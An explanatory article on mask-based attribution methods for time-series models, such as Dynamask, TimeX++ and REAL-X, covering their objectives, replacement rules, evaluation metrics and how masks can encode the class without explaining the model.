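# Masking-based attribution for time series: trivial and out-of-distribution explanations

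## What does a mask explanation of a time series claim?

A time series is a sequence of measurements in time order, such as a patient's heart rate every hour or a river's level every ten minutes. If it tracks several quantities, it forms a table with a row for each of T time steps and a column for each of D variables. Neural networks trained on such tables forecast floods, classify heartbeats and estimate a hospital patient's risk of death. The trained network, written f, takes the table and returns a prediction, usually with no indication of which entries produced it. Attribution methods try to identify those entries by scoring how much each one mattered for a given prediction.

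Mask methods get these scores by experiment. They keep some entries, write other values over the rest, run f on the altered table and compare the two outputs. Fong and Vedaldi (2017), in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, developed the approach for images, and Crabbé and van der Schaar (2021), in *Explaining Time Series Predictions with Dynamic Masks*, brought it to multivariate time series with a method called Dynamask. The experiment needs a mask and a replacement. The mask m is a table of the same shape as the series, filled with numbers from 0 to 1. The replacement r is another table of that shape, and it holds the values that go in where readings come out. The altered series is

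x′ = m · x + (1 − m) · r

with the multiplication done entry by entry. Where m = 1 the reading stays, where m = 0 the replacement takes its place, and m = 0.5 gives an even blend. Authors then present m itself as the explanation, with high values marking the entries that mattered.

Such a mask supports the fairly narrow claim that f gives the same output when these readings are left in place and r is used everywhere else. The claim is about the model, whether or not its prediction was right. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *TimeX++*, make this explicit by requiring the kept readings to suffice for the model's output, not for the true label. The claim also describes how f responds to x′, a series that no sensor recorded and that may look unlike anything in the training data. It depends on the choice of r as well. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey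 of the wider field, argue that every attribution depends on such a point of comparison and that no method is free of assumptions.

### Two alarms worked by hand

Suppose a single variable has the readings (1, 1, 1, 5, 1, 1), and the model raises an alarm if any reading exceeds 4. The replacement value is 0 at every time step.

The preservation objective is to keep as few readings as possible while the alarm stays on. The mask (0, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0) produces (0, 0, 0, 5, 0, 0), which still sets off the alarm. Keeping nothing produces six zeros, which don't set it off, so the smallest 0/1 mask that works keeps only the fourth reading. The deletion objective is to remove as few readings as possible while turning the alarm off. Replacing the fourth reading gives (1, 1, 1, 0, 1, 1), which turns the alarm off, and replacing any other single reading leaves it on, so this objective also selects the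 fourth reading, the spike.

Fong and Vedaldi, who call these the preservation game and the deletion game, turn each into a quantity to minimise. Write s for the model's score, here 1 for an alarm and 0 for silence, and λ for a price per reading:

- preservation: λ · (sum of m) − s(x′)
- deletion: λ · (sum of 1 − m) + s(x′)

The loss is λ − 1 if the mask keeps the spike and 0 if it keeps nothing, so the preservation mask marks the spike when λ is below 1.

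If the readings are instead (1, 5, 1, 1, 5, 1), keeping only the second reading sets off the alarm, and so does keeping only the fifth. Each spike is therefore sufficient. But replacing the second gives (1, 0, 1, 1, 5, 1), and the alarm still sounds because of the fifth. It also sounds if only the fifth is replaced, so neither spike is necessary by itself. Replacing both stops the alarm, so the pair is necessary.

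The two objectives now give different answers. Preservation keeps one spike, and since two masks tie for the minimum, which spike it keeps is an accident of the fitting procedure. Deletion has to remove both, which gives an objective value of 2λ, whereas removing nothing gives 1. For any λ between ½ and 1, the deletion mask therefore removes nothing, even though preservation still marks a spike. The preservation mask (0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0) shows that the second reading was enough. It gives no ground for concluding that the fifth reading played no part, though someone shown the mask could easily do so.

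The pattern reverses for a model whose alarm requires two readings above 4. Each spike is then necessary but not sufficient, so deletion needs to remove only one spike, while preservation has to keep both.

### Sufficiency and necessity in general

Philosophers have long worked with logical, probabilistic and causal versions of necessity and sufficiency, as *Local Explanations via Necessity and Sufficiency* (2021) recounts. For masks, the most useful definitions come from *Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* (2024). They replace the readings that aren't kept with random draws from a chosen reference distribution and average the predictions of the model f over those draws. A set of readings is ε-sufficient if keeping it and replacing the rest gives an average within ε of the original prediction. It is ε-necessary if replacing only that set gives an average within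 ε of the average when every reading is replaced.

That second condition requires more than a change in the output. Suppose a model puts a patient's risk at 0.9 and masking a few readings lowers it to 0.7. The readings had an effect, but they are necessary in this sense only if 0.7 is about what the model returns when it has no real readings. For a yes-or-no alarm, having an effect and being necessary are the same. *Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations* (2020) offers a more graded test. It measures necessity by changing one feature alone and checking whether the output can flip. It measures sufficiency by holding that feature fixed, varying all the others, and scoring how rarely the output flips.

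In *Beyond Sufficiency*, Ma, Shi and colleagues (2026) argue that most mask methods for time series test only sufficiency, and they illustrate the risk with an electrocardiogram. During a heart attack, the ST segment of the trace rises in some leads and often falls in the opposing ones. Either pattern alone, they suggest, can preserve the diagnosis. Yet in a model that relies mainly on the rise, masking the rise flips the prediction, while masking the fall does not. This cannot happen in the alarm model, where a spike that triggers the alarm alone also triggers it alongside any other readings. In the cardiac example, either some of the other readings must count against the diagnosis, or the values that replaced them must have counted in favour of it. *Sufficient and Necessary Explanations* rules out this problem with a stricter condition, calling a set super-sufficient if the prediction stays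 the same whichever other readings are restored.

Gradient-based attribution, the main alternative to masking, measures how much the output changes when an entry changes by a tiny amount. In the alarm example, it returns zero for every reading, including the spike, because moving a reading from 5 to 5.01 doesn't change the output. Unlike a mask, however, a gradient has a sign. Enguehard (2023) concedes in *Learning Perturbations to Explain Time Series Predictions* that a mask cannot distinguish readings that raised a prediction from readings that lowered it.

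### Grading a mask against a known answer

On artificial data, the experimenter decides which readings are important and can check an attribution against them. A threshold flags every reading whose score reaches it. Precision is the share of flagged readings that are important, and recall is the share of important readings that are flagged. AUP and AUR, the areas under the precision and recall curves, average precision and recall over all thresholds between 0 and 1. AUPRC is the area under the curve of precision against recall, so it depends only on the order in which the attribution ranks the readings.

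If both spikes in the earlier two-spike series count as important, the mask (0, 1, 0, 0, 0.4, 0) selects both at thresholds up to 0.4 and only the spike with mask value 1 above that. Precision is 1 throughout, so AUP is 1. Recall is 1 for the first 0.4 of the range and ½ for the remaining 0.6, so AUR is 0.7. AUPRC is 1 because both spikes rank above every other time step. A mask of all ones has an AUR of 1 but an AUP of ⅓.

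A method can therefore get high recall by flagging most of the entries. In one of Crabbé and van der Schaar's experiments, exactly a third of the entries mattered. Integrated gradients, which averages the gradient along a path from a reference input to the real one, reached an AUR of 0.78 against Dynamask's 0.70, but it flagged 87% of the entries at a threshold of 0.5. Dynamask flagged 32% and had a higher AUP, 0.88 against 0.56.

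These grades assume that the model uses all the signals the experimenter planted. Ismail, Gunady and colleagues (2020), in *Benchmarking Deep Learning Interpretability in Time Series Predictions*, point out that it may not need to. A network trained on series with two spikes could learn to use only one, and an attribution that correctly showed this would get a lower recall score. The usual fallback is to mask the top-ranked readings and look for a drop in accuracy, but they find a similar ambiguity there. If accuracy doesn't drop, the attribution may have picked the wrong readings, or it may have picked the right ones while unmasked readings carried the same information.

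### Binary masks and fixed replacements

The phrase "fixed binary mask" combines two separate choices. "Binary" means that each mask entry is 0 or 1, while "fixed" usually describes what replaces the masked values. Enguehard, for example, objects that earlier methods learn the mask but decide the replacement in advance.

Papers often define the problem with a binary mask but solve a relaxed version, because binary masks are impractical to optimise directly. *Towards A Unified Information Bottleneck Framework for Time Series Explanations* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) does this, as *TimeX++* did two years earlier. The hospital records that Crabbé and van der Schaar used have 31 variables over 48 hours, or 1,488 entries per patient, so there are 2 to the power 1,488 possible binary masks. That number has 448 digits, which is far too many masks to try. A mask that jumps between 0 and 1 also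 has no gradient for an optimiser to follow.

Dynamask starts every entry at 0.5 and applies a growing penalty that pulls the values towards 0 or 1. TimeX++ learns a probability for each entry, draws a random 0/1 mask from those probabilities, and passes the gradient back as if the draw had been smooth. Random binary draws make training noisy, so ContraLSP, introduced in *Explaining Time Series via Contrastive and Locally Sparse Perturbations* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), adds random noise to a learned value and clips the result to the range from 0 to 1. This leaves most entries near 0 or 1.

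None of this determines what replaces the masked values. *CoLaX* (2026) uses a strictly binary mask and a formula that fills each gap with a straight line. Enguehard's method, which later papers call Extrmask, uses a soft mask, and a network learns the replacement values.

| Method | Mask during fitting | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Dynamask, Crabbé and van der Schaar | soft, pulled towards 0 and 1 | fixed: blur or moving average |
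| Extrmask, Enguehard | soft | learned |
| ContraLSP, Liu and colleagues | noisy values clipped to 0–1 | learned |
| TimeX++, Liu and colleagues | random draws of 0 or 1 | learned |
| *CoLaX* | 0 or 1 for a whole time step | fixed: linear interpolation |

Many of the problems with mask explanations come from the right-hand column. In the earlier example with a single spike of 5, suppose the mask can be soft. With a replacement of 0, the blended fourth reading is 5m, and the alarm stays on as long as m is above 0.8. With a replacement of 1, m only has to exceed 0.75, and with 3 it has to exceed 0.5. With 4.5, the alarm sounds even if the mask is zero everywhere. The preservation objective pushes m down to its limit each time, so the same spike, for the same model, scores about 0.8, 0.75, 0.5 or 0 depending on the replacement.

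In an experiment with TimeX++ on electrocardiograms, how the altered series was built mattered far more than whether the mask was binary. A known part of each heartbeat served as the right answer, and the full method reached an AUPRC of 0.66. Leaving the mask soft lowered AUPRC to 0.62 and slightly raised AUP. Dropping the term that holds the altered series close to the kept readings plus random noise lowered AUPRC to 0.15. This is only a rough comparison, since it covers one method on one dataset and the dropped term constrains the kept readings as well as the replacements.

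### Why time series are harder than images

The replacement problem also arises with images. Fong and Vedaldi had to decide what "deleting" part of a photograph means, and tried replacing it with a constant colour, random noise or a blur. But in a photograph of a dog, a viewer can usually check whether the highlighted patch contains the dog, whereas nobody can check 31 columns of laboratory values at a glance.

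The order of time steps adds another difficulty. Crabbé and van der Schaar describe a simple trading model that recommends selling just after a price peak. A price is a peak only relative to the prices before and after it, so the model needs three consecutive prices, and a method that treats each one as a separate feature loses that context. Ismail and colleagues found a related failure when they ran gradient and simple replacement methods on synthetic series. The methods often located the right time steps but gave high scores to nearly every variable at those steps, whether or not it was informative.

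Patterns in time series also recur at long distances, whereas a blur works tolerably on images because nearby pixels tend to carry related information. Enguehard's counterexample is a series of regular spikes in which only the last, larger spike could matter. Blurring or averaging away an ordinary spike breaks the pattern, and a method may then score that spike as important because of the break. Repetition also creates redundancy, which is why the two-spike alarm has two sufficient readings and no necessary one.

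Time series also have no natural value for "absent". *Evaluation of Local Explanation Methods for Multivariate Time Series Forecasting* (2020) contrasts them with text, where a method can zero out a word without much harm. In a series of measurements, zero is itself a measurement. For example, a heart rate of zero is an emergency, and *Towards a Rigorous Evaluation of XAI Methods on Time Series* (2019) warns that a zero can signal an anomaly. The meaning of zero also depends on how the data were prepared. Enguehard's hospital data are normalised, so a zero there stands for the variable's average over the whole dataset. *timeXplain* (2020) calls the choice of a good replacement series "non-trivial" and offers six options: zeros, two kinds of average, two kinds of noise, and a stretch of another real series.

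## How does Dynamask find the time steps that matter?

Dynamask adapts a technique for explaining photographs, and most of its parts respond to difficulties that the image methods ran into.

### The image methods behind it

Fong and Vedaldi fit their masks by gradient descent. An optimiser works out how a small change to each mask value would alter the objective, moves every value slightly in the direction that lowers it, and repeats this 300 times. When the objective contained only the class score and a penalty on the mask's size, some masks lowered the score by adding patterns that disturb the network. One deletion mask added fine swirls around the rim of a cup, and another left a pole intact and added sharp shapes to the sky. These masks showed little about what the network had used in the original photographs.

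Fong and Vedaldi therefore added a price on unevenness, and the deletion objective became

λ₁ · (sum of 1 − m) + λ₂ · (unevenness of m) + s(x′)

where unevenness grows with the differences between neighbouring mask values, so that a swirl costs more than a plain blob. They also built each mask on a coarse 28 × 28 grid before enlarging it, and shifted it at random by a few pixels during fitting so that its effect couldn't depend on exact alignment. With these changes the masks could reveal real quirks of a classifier. In a "chocolate sauce" picture, the mask covered a spoon rather than the jar of sauce, and editing the picture by hand confirmed that losing the spoon hurt the score more.

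Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi (2019), in *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks*, object that the class score and the two penalties, on area and unevenness, have no common unit. Each choice of penalty weights gives a different mask, with no clear way to compare them. The deletion mask for the two-spike alarm has the same problem, since it depends on λ.

They solve this by fixing the mask's area. For a given share of the image, they look for the mask of that size with the highest class score. They repeat the search for shares of 5, 10, 20, 40, 60 and 80%, and keep the smallest mask whose score reaches a chosen level, usually the score of the untouched image. They call this mask extremal. Calling a mask extremal is informative because it also means that no smaller mask reaches the level. On 98.45% of the validation images in ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled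 photographs, the score never fell as the area grew towards the extremal size.

Crabbé and van der Schaar reuse the fixed area and the search for the smallest area that works, but change what replaces a masked entry, how the method measures success, and how it keeps the mask smooth.

### Three ways to replace a reading

All of Dynamask's replacement rules draw on nearby readings of the same variable, so a masked heart rate becomes some average of heart rates and never mixes with blood pressure. Write x(t, i) for the reading of variable i at time t. The moving average takes the W readings on either side together with the reading itself:

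r(t, i) = [x(t − W, i) + … + x(t + W, i)] / (2W + 1)

The past-only average stops at the current time step:

r(t, i) = [x(t − W, i) + … + x(t, i)] / (W + 1)

Both then use the blend x′ = m · x + (1 − m) · r. The temporal Gaussian blur has no separate r. It replaces the reading with a weighted average over the whole series, where a reading d steps away gets a weight of

g(d) = exp(−d² / 2σ²), with σ = σ_max · (1 − m(t, i))

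and the weights are rescaled to sum to 1. At m = 1 the bell curve has no width and the reading stays as it is. As m falls, the curve widens and more of the neighbouring readings enter the average.

The past-only average suits a model that makes predictions as readings arrive. A centred window would mix later readings into earlier time steps, so the model could use information that was not yet available. All three rules keep the altered series near its local level, whereas replacing values with zero would not. They also assume that the local average contains little of the information the model uses, and that someone can choose a sensible W or σ_max.

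The single-spike alarm from before, with readings (1, 1, 1, 5, 1, 1) and a trigger above 4, shows how much the rules can differ:

| Rule | Spike when m = 0 | Alarm stays on while m is above |
|---|---|---|
| Moving average, W = 1 | 2.33 | 0.625 |
| Past-only average, W = 1 | 3 | 0.5 |
| Gaussian blur, σ_max = 1 | 2.60 | 0.47 |

Even a fully masked spike stays well above its neighbours, because each average includes the spike itself. The spike also raises its neighbours when they are masked. Under the moving average, a fully masked third reading rises from 1 to 2.33. *CGS-Mask* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2023), a later method with strictly binary masks, offers a moving average that leaves out the reading it replaces.

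Soft mask values are also harder to interpret under the blur. With σ_max = 1, a mask value of 0.8 gives each adjacent reading a weight of about four millionths, so the model receives the original reading almost unchanged, rather than 80% of it mixed with 20% of something else.

A variable that hardly changes is a more serious problem. If a patient's heart rate is 140 for all 48 hours, every rule replaces 140 with 140. The mask can be zero throughout that column without changing the prediction, even if the model treats a rate of 140 as a strong sign of danger. The rules test whether a reading's departure from its surroundings matters, so they can't detect the importance of a sustained abnormal level.

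Crabbé and van der Schaar found that masks fitted with the three rules agreed on 80–85% of inputs. How reassuring this is depends on how many inputs the masks marked. Two unrelated masks would agree on 56% of inputs by chance if each marked a third of them, and on 82% if each marked a tenth.

### The three terms of the loss

Dynamask fits a separate mask to each series by minimising

error + λ_a · (area penalty) + λ_c · (jump penalty)

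The error compares the model's output on the altered series with its output on the original. For a model that predicts quantities, it is the sum of (f(x′) − f(x))² over all outputs. For a classifier it is the cross-entropy

−Σ f_c(x) · log f_c(x′)

summed over the classes c, where f_c is the probability that the model gives to class c. The true label appears in neither formula. The cross-entropy doesn't reach zero even when the two outputs are identical. For a two-class prediction of 0.9 its minimum is 0.33.

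Dynamask's aim of matching the original prediction is stricter than that of the image methods, which look for the highest class score. Fong and colleagues show a photograph in which the best 15% of the image scored higher than the whole. For Dynamask, a score well above the original would be an error, as would a score below it. The stricter aim fits a claim about reproducing the prediction, and it lets a mask keep readings that lower the prediction, since the output would be too high without them.

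The area penalty comes from Fong and colleagues. It sorts all the mask values from lowest to highest and adds up the squared differences from a target list. For an area a, the target contains (1 − a) · T · D zeros followed by a · T · D ones. With four entries and a = ½, the target is (0, 0, 1, 1). The mask (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) has a penalty of 1. The mask (0.9, 0.1, 0.2, 0.8) sorts to (0.1, 0.2, 0.8, 0.9) and has a penalty of 0.10, while (1, 0, 0, 1) has a penalty of 0. All three masks sum to 2, so a penalty on the sum alone would be the same for each. The sorted penalty controls the size of the mask and pushes its values towards 0 and 1, without favouring any particular position. It assumes that importance divides cleanly into two groups and that a is about right. If a is too large, the penalty pushes the mask to mark readings that make no difference to the prediction.

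The penalty weight λ_a grows about a thousandfold during fitting. The penalty pulls the currently highest entries towards 1 and the rest towards 0. All the entries start at 0.5, so a large initial weight would push an arbitrary set of them towards 1. A small initial weight lets the error term separate the entries first, and the growing penalty then pushes them towards 0 or 1 according to that ranking.

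The jump penalty adds up |m(t + 1, i) − m(t, i)| over all time steps and variables. For one variable over six time steps, the mask (0, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0) has a penalty of 2 and the scattered mask (1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0) has a penalty of 5, though each marks three readings. The penalty applies only along time, since the order of the variables is arbitrary. It makes the mask easier to read and discourages the intricate patterns that troubled Fong and Vedaldi. But it assumes that importance lasts for a while. That seems reasonable for a fever but less so for isolated irregular heartbeats, where the penalty favours marking the ordinary beats in between.

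Putting smoothness into the loss also brings back some of the balancing problem that the fixed area was meant to remove, because the user has to decide how much prediction error to accept for a smoother mask. Fong and colleagues don't have to make this choice. They want the area to be almost exactly right, so they can make its weight λ_a as large as numerical precision allows, and the exact value hardly matters. They need no weight for smoothness because they search only among masks that are already smooth.

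Crabbé and van der Schaar also describe a deletion variant, which replaces the marked readings and maximises the error instead of minimising it. Both variants need the gradient of f with respect to its input, so f is not strictly a black box. The alarm model's gradient is zero, so the optimiser would have no direction in which to adjust the mask. Lu and colleagues avoid gradients by evolving masks with a genetic algorithm. Sarpong and Commey describe another gradient-free method, RISE, which runs the model on many random masks and averages the results.

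### Searching for the smallest area that works

Nobody knows the right area in advance, so Dynamask fits a mask for each of several areas and chooses among them. The user sets an error threshold ε, and the extremal mask is the one with the smallest area whose error is below ε:

a* = the smallest a for which error(m_a) < ε

The threshold is easier to interpret than a penalty per reading because it sets how closely the altered series must reproduce the prediction. The user still has to choose the threshold, and a looser one gives a smaller mask.

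For the two-spike alarm, the extremal mask has an area of one sixth and marks only one spike. Shrinking a mask to the smallest workable area makes such omissions more likely, because the search discards anything redundant.

The claim that no smaller mask would do also depends on the optimiser finding the best mask at each area, which gradient descent on a neural network cannot guarantee. If a 10% mask fails, it may be because no tenth of the readings suffices, or only because the optimiser missed the right tenth. The search also covers only the areas the user lists. If the user tries 10% and 20% and only the 20% mask succeeds, a 15% mask might still have been enough.

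The search also takes a lot of computation, since trying twenty candidate areas means fitting twenty masks for every series. Enguehard cites this computation and the difficulty of choosing an area for complex data as reasons for leaving the area penalty out of his own method, Extrmask. Extrmask therefore does not search for an extremal mask, despite its name.

His software library tint includes a reimplementation of Dynamask that selects the area differently. For each area, it adds up the prediction error over all the series it receives, then keeps the single area with the lowest total, without applying a threshold. Under the preservation objective, keeping more readings usually makes the prediction easier to match, so this rule tends to select the largest area on the list. A Dynamask score from the library may therefore differ from the published method's score even when the replacement rules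 and the loss are the same.

### Mask information and mask entropy

Crabbé and van der Schaar want a mask to be easy to read as well as accurate, and they propose two quantities to measure this. For a chosen set of entries,

- mask information = −Σ ln(1 − m)
- mask entropy = −Σ [m · ln m + (1 − m) · ln(1 − m)]

Information rises as mask values approach 1. An entry at 0 contributes nothing, one at 0.5 contributes 0.69 and one at 0.9 contributes 2.30. Entropy is highest at 0.5, where an entry contributes 0.69, and falls to zero at 0 and 1.

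In their example, one mask gives three of ten entries a value of 0.9 and the other seven a value of 0, while another mask gives all ten a value of 0.5. Both masks have information of about 6.9 (3 × 2.30 and 10 × 0.69), but the entropy is 0.98 for the first and 6.93 for the second. A reader can use the first mask because it picks out three entries, while the second doesn't distinguish among the ten.

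Low entropy shows that a mask is sharp, but a sharp mask can still be wrong. If the three readings at 0.9 had no effect on the model, the entropy would still be 0.98. Lu and colleagues report zero entropy for their method on every dataset. Their masks contain only 0s and 1s, so the entropy would be zero even if the masks were drawn at random.

When the truly important entries are known, Crabbé and van der Schaar compute the mask's information and entropy over those entries only. High information then requires high scores on those entries, but a mask close to 1 everywhere also has high information, and its entropy is close to zero. At exactly 1, the information is infinite. Neither quantity penalises a mask for marking too many entries, so both need a measure of precision alongside them.

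### The white-box experiments

For the first tests, Crabbé and van der Schaar wrote the function themselves, so they knew which entries it used. Each series had 50 variables and 50 time steps, and each value depended partly on the few before it. At each time step, the function added up the squares of the readings inside a chosen block of the table and ignored the rest. The block covered 5 variables over 25 time steps in the "rare features" version and 25 variables over 5 time steps in the "rare times" version, so 125 of the 2,500 entries (5%) mattered in each. They ran each version ten times.

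AUP was close to 1 for every method because nearly everything they flagged was important, so the methods differed mainly in AUR. With rare features, Dynamask reached an AUR of 0.58, while the baselines, including integrated gradients and replacing one reading at a time, reached 0.14 to 0.16. With rare times, Dynamask reached 0.68. Lu and colleagues repeated the experiment with zeros as replacements and obtained similar figures for Dynamask, 0.58 and 0.63.

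Most of the gap probably comes from the scale of the scores rather than from differences in the ability to find the block. A reading with a score of 0.4 counts as flagged at every threshold up to 0.4, so AUR is the average score of the important readings. In this function, replacing a reading x in the block with zero changes the output by x², and integrated gradients measured from zero also gives it a score of x². Readings outside the block get zero from both methods, so these baselines rank every important reading above every unimportant one.

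Their AUR is low because the scores are uneven. If the largest score is set to 1 and the readings are roughly normally distributed, the 125 squared readings average about 0.13, close to the reported 0.14. Dynamask scores higher because its area penalty pushes the values towards 1. Whether that is an improvement depends on the purpose. A reading of 0.1 adds only 0.01 to the sum of squares, so a user might well prefer an attribution that gives it a low score, but in the experiment it counts as much as a reading of 3.

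Crabbé and van der Schaar also gave Dynamask some information about the size of the block. They limited the search to areas up to 0.05, the true share of important entries, and kept the mask with the lowest error instead of the smallest mask with an error below a threshold. Keeping all 125 important entries reproduces the output exactly, so the lowest error should occur at the upper limit, which was the correct area. They switched off the jump penalty here as well. The results therefore support the error and area terms when Dynamask is given roughly the right area, but they do not test the extremal search or the smoothing.

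### The hidden Markov experiment

The other synthetic test used a trained network. Crabbé and van der Schaar generated 1,000 series, each with three variables and 200 time steps, from a hidden Markov model, a process that switches at random between states that an observer cannot see. The model had two states. The current state set the distribution of all three variables and which one determined the label. In one state, the probability of a positive label was 1 / (1 + e^(−x₂)), and in the other x₃ replaced x₂. The formula never used x₁. They trained a recurrent network, which reads a series step by step and carries a memory forward, to predict the label at every time step.

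A third of the entries were important by this definition. In this experiment, Dynamask marked 32% of the inputs as important and integrated gradients marked 87%. Dynamask's share is close to the correct one, but the search was again helped by its range of mask areas, from 0.15 to 0.35. A mask that satisfied the area penalty could not have marked 87%. The comparison also depends on how integrated gradients was rescaled, since its scores don't naturally fall between 0 and 1.

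The answer key is also questionable. The network isn't given the state, so it has to infer the state from the readings to determine whether the label depends on x₂ or x₃. Each state has its own averages for the variables, so even readings that the label formula doesn't use can help identify the state. A network that learned the task well would probably use some of those readings, and a mask that correctly marked them would lose precision.

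Some details in the appendix cannot be right. It gives the threshold ε as 0.9 times the error of a mask of all ones. That mask leaves the series unchanged, so its error is already the lowest possible, and no mask could get below nine tenths of it. The appendix also lists the same transition probabilities, 0.1 and 0.9, for both states. Taken literally, this would make each state independent of the previous one, which is not normally true of a hidden Markov model.

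Enguehard later reran the hidden Markov experiment and got the reverse of the 2021 result, with integrated gradients higher in precision and Dynamask higher in recall. He said some of his results, in this experiment and on the hospital records, differed from the published ones because of several issues in the original Dynamask code.

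## How can a mask meet its objective and still explain nothing?

Dynamask fits a separate mask to each series. Other methods train an explainer, a network that takes any series and returns a mask for it, and judge its masks over a whole dataset. Some explainers reach the best possible score on a common objective from information theory while marking readings that had no effect on the model. Their masks are trivial explanations because they meet the objective without showing what the model used.

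### The information bottleneck

Entropy measures uncertainty in bits. If a quantity A takes each of its values with some probability p, its entropy is H(A) = −Σ p · log₂ p, which gives 1 bit for a fair coin and 3 bits for a fair eight-sided die. Mutual information is the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another:

I(A; B) = H(A) − H(A | B)

Here H(A | B) is the average uncertainty about A that remains once B is known. If you can tell from B how the coin fell, the mutual information is 1 bit, and if B is independent of the coin, it is 0.

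Let X be a series, Y the class that the model f gives it, and X′ the series with every masked reading set to zero. The information bottleneck objective is to choose the explainer that maximises

I(Y; X′) − α · I(X; X′)

The first term measures how well someone could infer the class from X′ alone. The second measures how much information X′ contains about the whole series, with a penalty of α per bit. The aim is to keep whatever determines the class and drop the rest.

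Since f computes Y from X, X′ contains at least as much information about X as about Y. With two equally likely classes and α below 1, no explainer can therefore score more than 1 − α. If α is above 1, an explainer scores highest by keeping none of the input.

### Signalling

In an appendix to *TimeX++*, Liu and colleagues give an example in which every reading is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the classifier f returns class 1 if the n-th reading is positive and class 0 otherwise. A good explainer always keeps the n-th reading. That reading carries 1 bit about the class and 1 bit about the series, so the explainer gets the maximum score, 1 − α.

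They then describe an explainer that keeps only the largest reading when the class is 0 and only the smallest when it is 1. A long series almost always contains both values, so a kept +1 means class 0 and a kept −1 means class 1. The kept reading is never the n-th, which has the opposite sign in each case. This is signalling, because the choice of reading reveals the class even though f ignored the reading itself. Liu and colleagues put I(X; X′) at about 1 bit, which would make this explainer optimal too.

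That count leaves out the position of the kept reading. If X′ shows, for example, that the 17th reading was +1, which had probability ½ beforehand, that adds a second bit. The total is 2 bits if the explainer picks at random among the readings with the right value. It is 3 bits if the explainer always picks the first one, because that also reveals the values of the readings before it. The signalling explainer therefore scores at most 1 − 2α, and the good explainer scores higher.

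The example works if every series also contains two readings that never vary, such as the entries for hours 1 and 2 in an hours-since-admission column, and f ignores both. Suppose an explainer keeps only the first of these readings when the class is 1 and only the second when it is 0. X′ then has two possible forms, one for each class, so it carries 1 bit about the class and 1 bit about the series. This explainer and the good one both score 1 − α.

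The two constant readings score strictly higher when the n-th reading can take more values. If the n-th reading takes eight equally likely values, four for each class, keeping it retains 3 bits and scores 1 − 3α, while the two constant readings still score 1 − α.

Huang, Shirani and Luo (2023), in *Factorized Explainer for Graph Neural Networks*, had already proved a general version for networks that classify graphs, meaning sets of nodes joined by links. Whenever the predicted class captures all the input's information about the label, some optimal explanation depends on the input only through that class. The proof replaces each explanation with a random draw from the explanations of inputs in the same class. The draw may contain parts that the input lacks, which the theorem permits because it limits only the explanation's expected size. A mask can show only readings that are in the input,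 which is why the ±1 example needs an extra bit and the version with constant readings doesn't.

*GNN Explanations that Do Not Explain and How to Find Them* (Azzolin, Teso and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the class depends on whether a graph has more blue nodes than red ones. Every graph also contains one green node and one violet node, the graph equivalent of constant readings in a time series. The explainer marks the green node for one class and the violet node for the other. The paper proves that five designs of self-explaining network, which choose an explanation first and classify from it, can reach the best possible accuracy this way.

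### Networks that learn the code

A signal is useful only if something can decode it. Mutual information counts anything that could be worked out from X′, so it assumes an ideal decoder. In practice, a second network can learn to decode the signal if it trains alongside the explainer.

In *Have We Learned to Explain?*, Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021) found that masks can meet their objective without explaining anything in two methods, L2X and INVASE. Each method trains a selector, which decides which inputs to keep, together with a predictor, which classifies from those inputs. Because the two networks learn together, the predictor can learn which class the selector's choices stand for. They also prove that if the inputs fully determine the class, and there are at least as many inputs as classes, the best selector keeps at most one input.

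On images of handwritten digits, L2X kept a single pixel and its predictor still reached 96.0% accuracy, against 97.8% for a model that used the whole image. To test whether the pixel's content could explain this accuracy, a separate predictor, EVAL-X, was trained on images with each pixel kept or hidden by a coin flip. These random masks carry no code for the digit, so EVAL-X could learn only from the visible pixels. Its accuracy on L2X's selections was 11.4%, barely above the 10% expected from guessing. The common check of retraining a model on the explainer's own masks could have missed the problem, because the new model can learn the code too.

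REAL-X, the proposed remedy, also trains its predictor only on random masks, while the selector learns to choose inputs that this predictor can use. Its accuracy on the digits fell from 93.8% to 86.7% under EVAL-X, while INVASE's fell from 93.1% to 50.3%. A joint method built with REAL-X's optimiser fell from 92.8% to 56.9%, so the optimiser doesn't explain the difference. The joint method selected few or no pixels for some 1s and 7s, so even an empty mask can encode the class.

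The same thing happened on chest X-rays, where the task was to recognise an enlarged heart and guessing would be right about half the time. L2X's accuracy fell from 75.0% to 54.0% under EVAL-X. Two radiologists also ranked the selections of four methods on 50 X-rays, with 1 as the best rank. REAL-X's average rank was 1.08 and L2X's was 3.57.

In a subtler form of encoding, the explainer leaves out readings that determine which other readings matter. Jethani and colleagues give the example of troponin, a blood marker of heart injury. A heart scan may be the best guide to a patient's risk of death when troponin is abnormal, and a chest X-ray may be the best guide when it is normal. An explainer that selects the scan for some patients and the X-ray for others reveals the troponin result without selecting it. In their synthetic tests, one variable determined which group of other variables set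 the label. REAL-X selected that variable every time, while the joint methods did so in 24% to 62% of cases. The hidden Markov data used to test Dynamask have a similar structure, since the state determines whether the label depends on x₂ or x₃.

Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024) define this problem, which they call encoding, in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*. An explanation encodes if knowing which inputs the explainer selected helps predict the label even when the values of those inputs are already known. The example with the two constant readings meets this definition because the label can be predicted perfectly from the selection, even though the values carry no information about it.

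Puli and colleagues also found a limit to REAL-X. When they allowed it to select only one input, it left out the deciding variable and encoded that variable's value in its choice of input on at least 80% of simulated inputs. They also built images in which a colour patch determined which of two animal pictures set the label, and REAL-X did the same on every image. EVAL-X scored this kind of selection at −0.41, better than the −0.61 for an explainer that always showed the same picture and so encoded nothing. Puli and colleagues therefore subtract a penalty for the information that the selection itself adds, which lowers the encoding explanation's score to −0.87 and leaves the constant one's at −0.61. Estimating the penalty requires another trained model, and a poor estimate can reverse the ranking.

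Networks can also learn such codes when explanations aren't limited to one input. Azzolin and colleagues trained self-explaining graph networks in the ordinary way, with settings that favoured small explanations. One network reached 98.9% accuracy on the red and blue graphs, yet its explanations included the irrelevant green and violet nodes. On digit images converted to graphs, the same design highlighted background pixels. Another design correctly marked the digit, so this kind of encoding is not inevitable.

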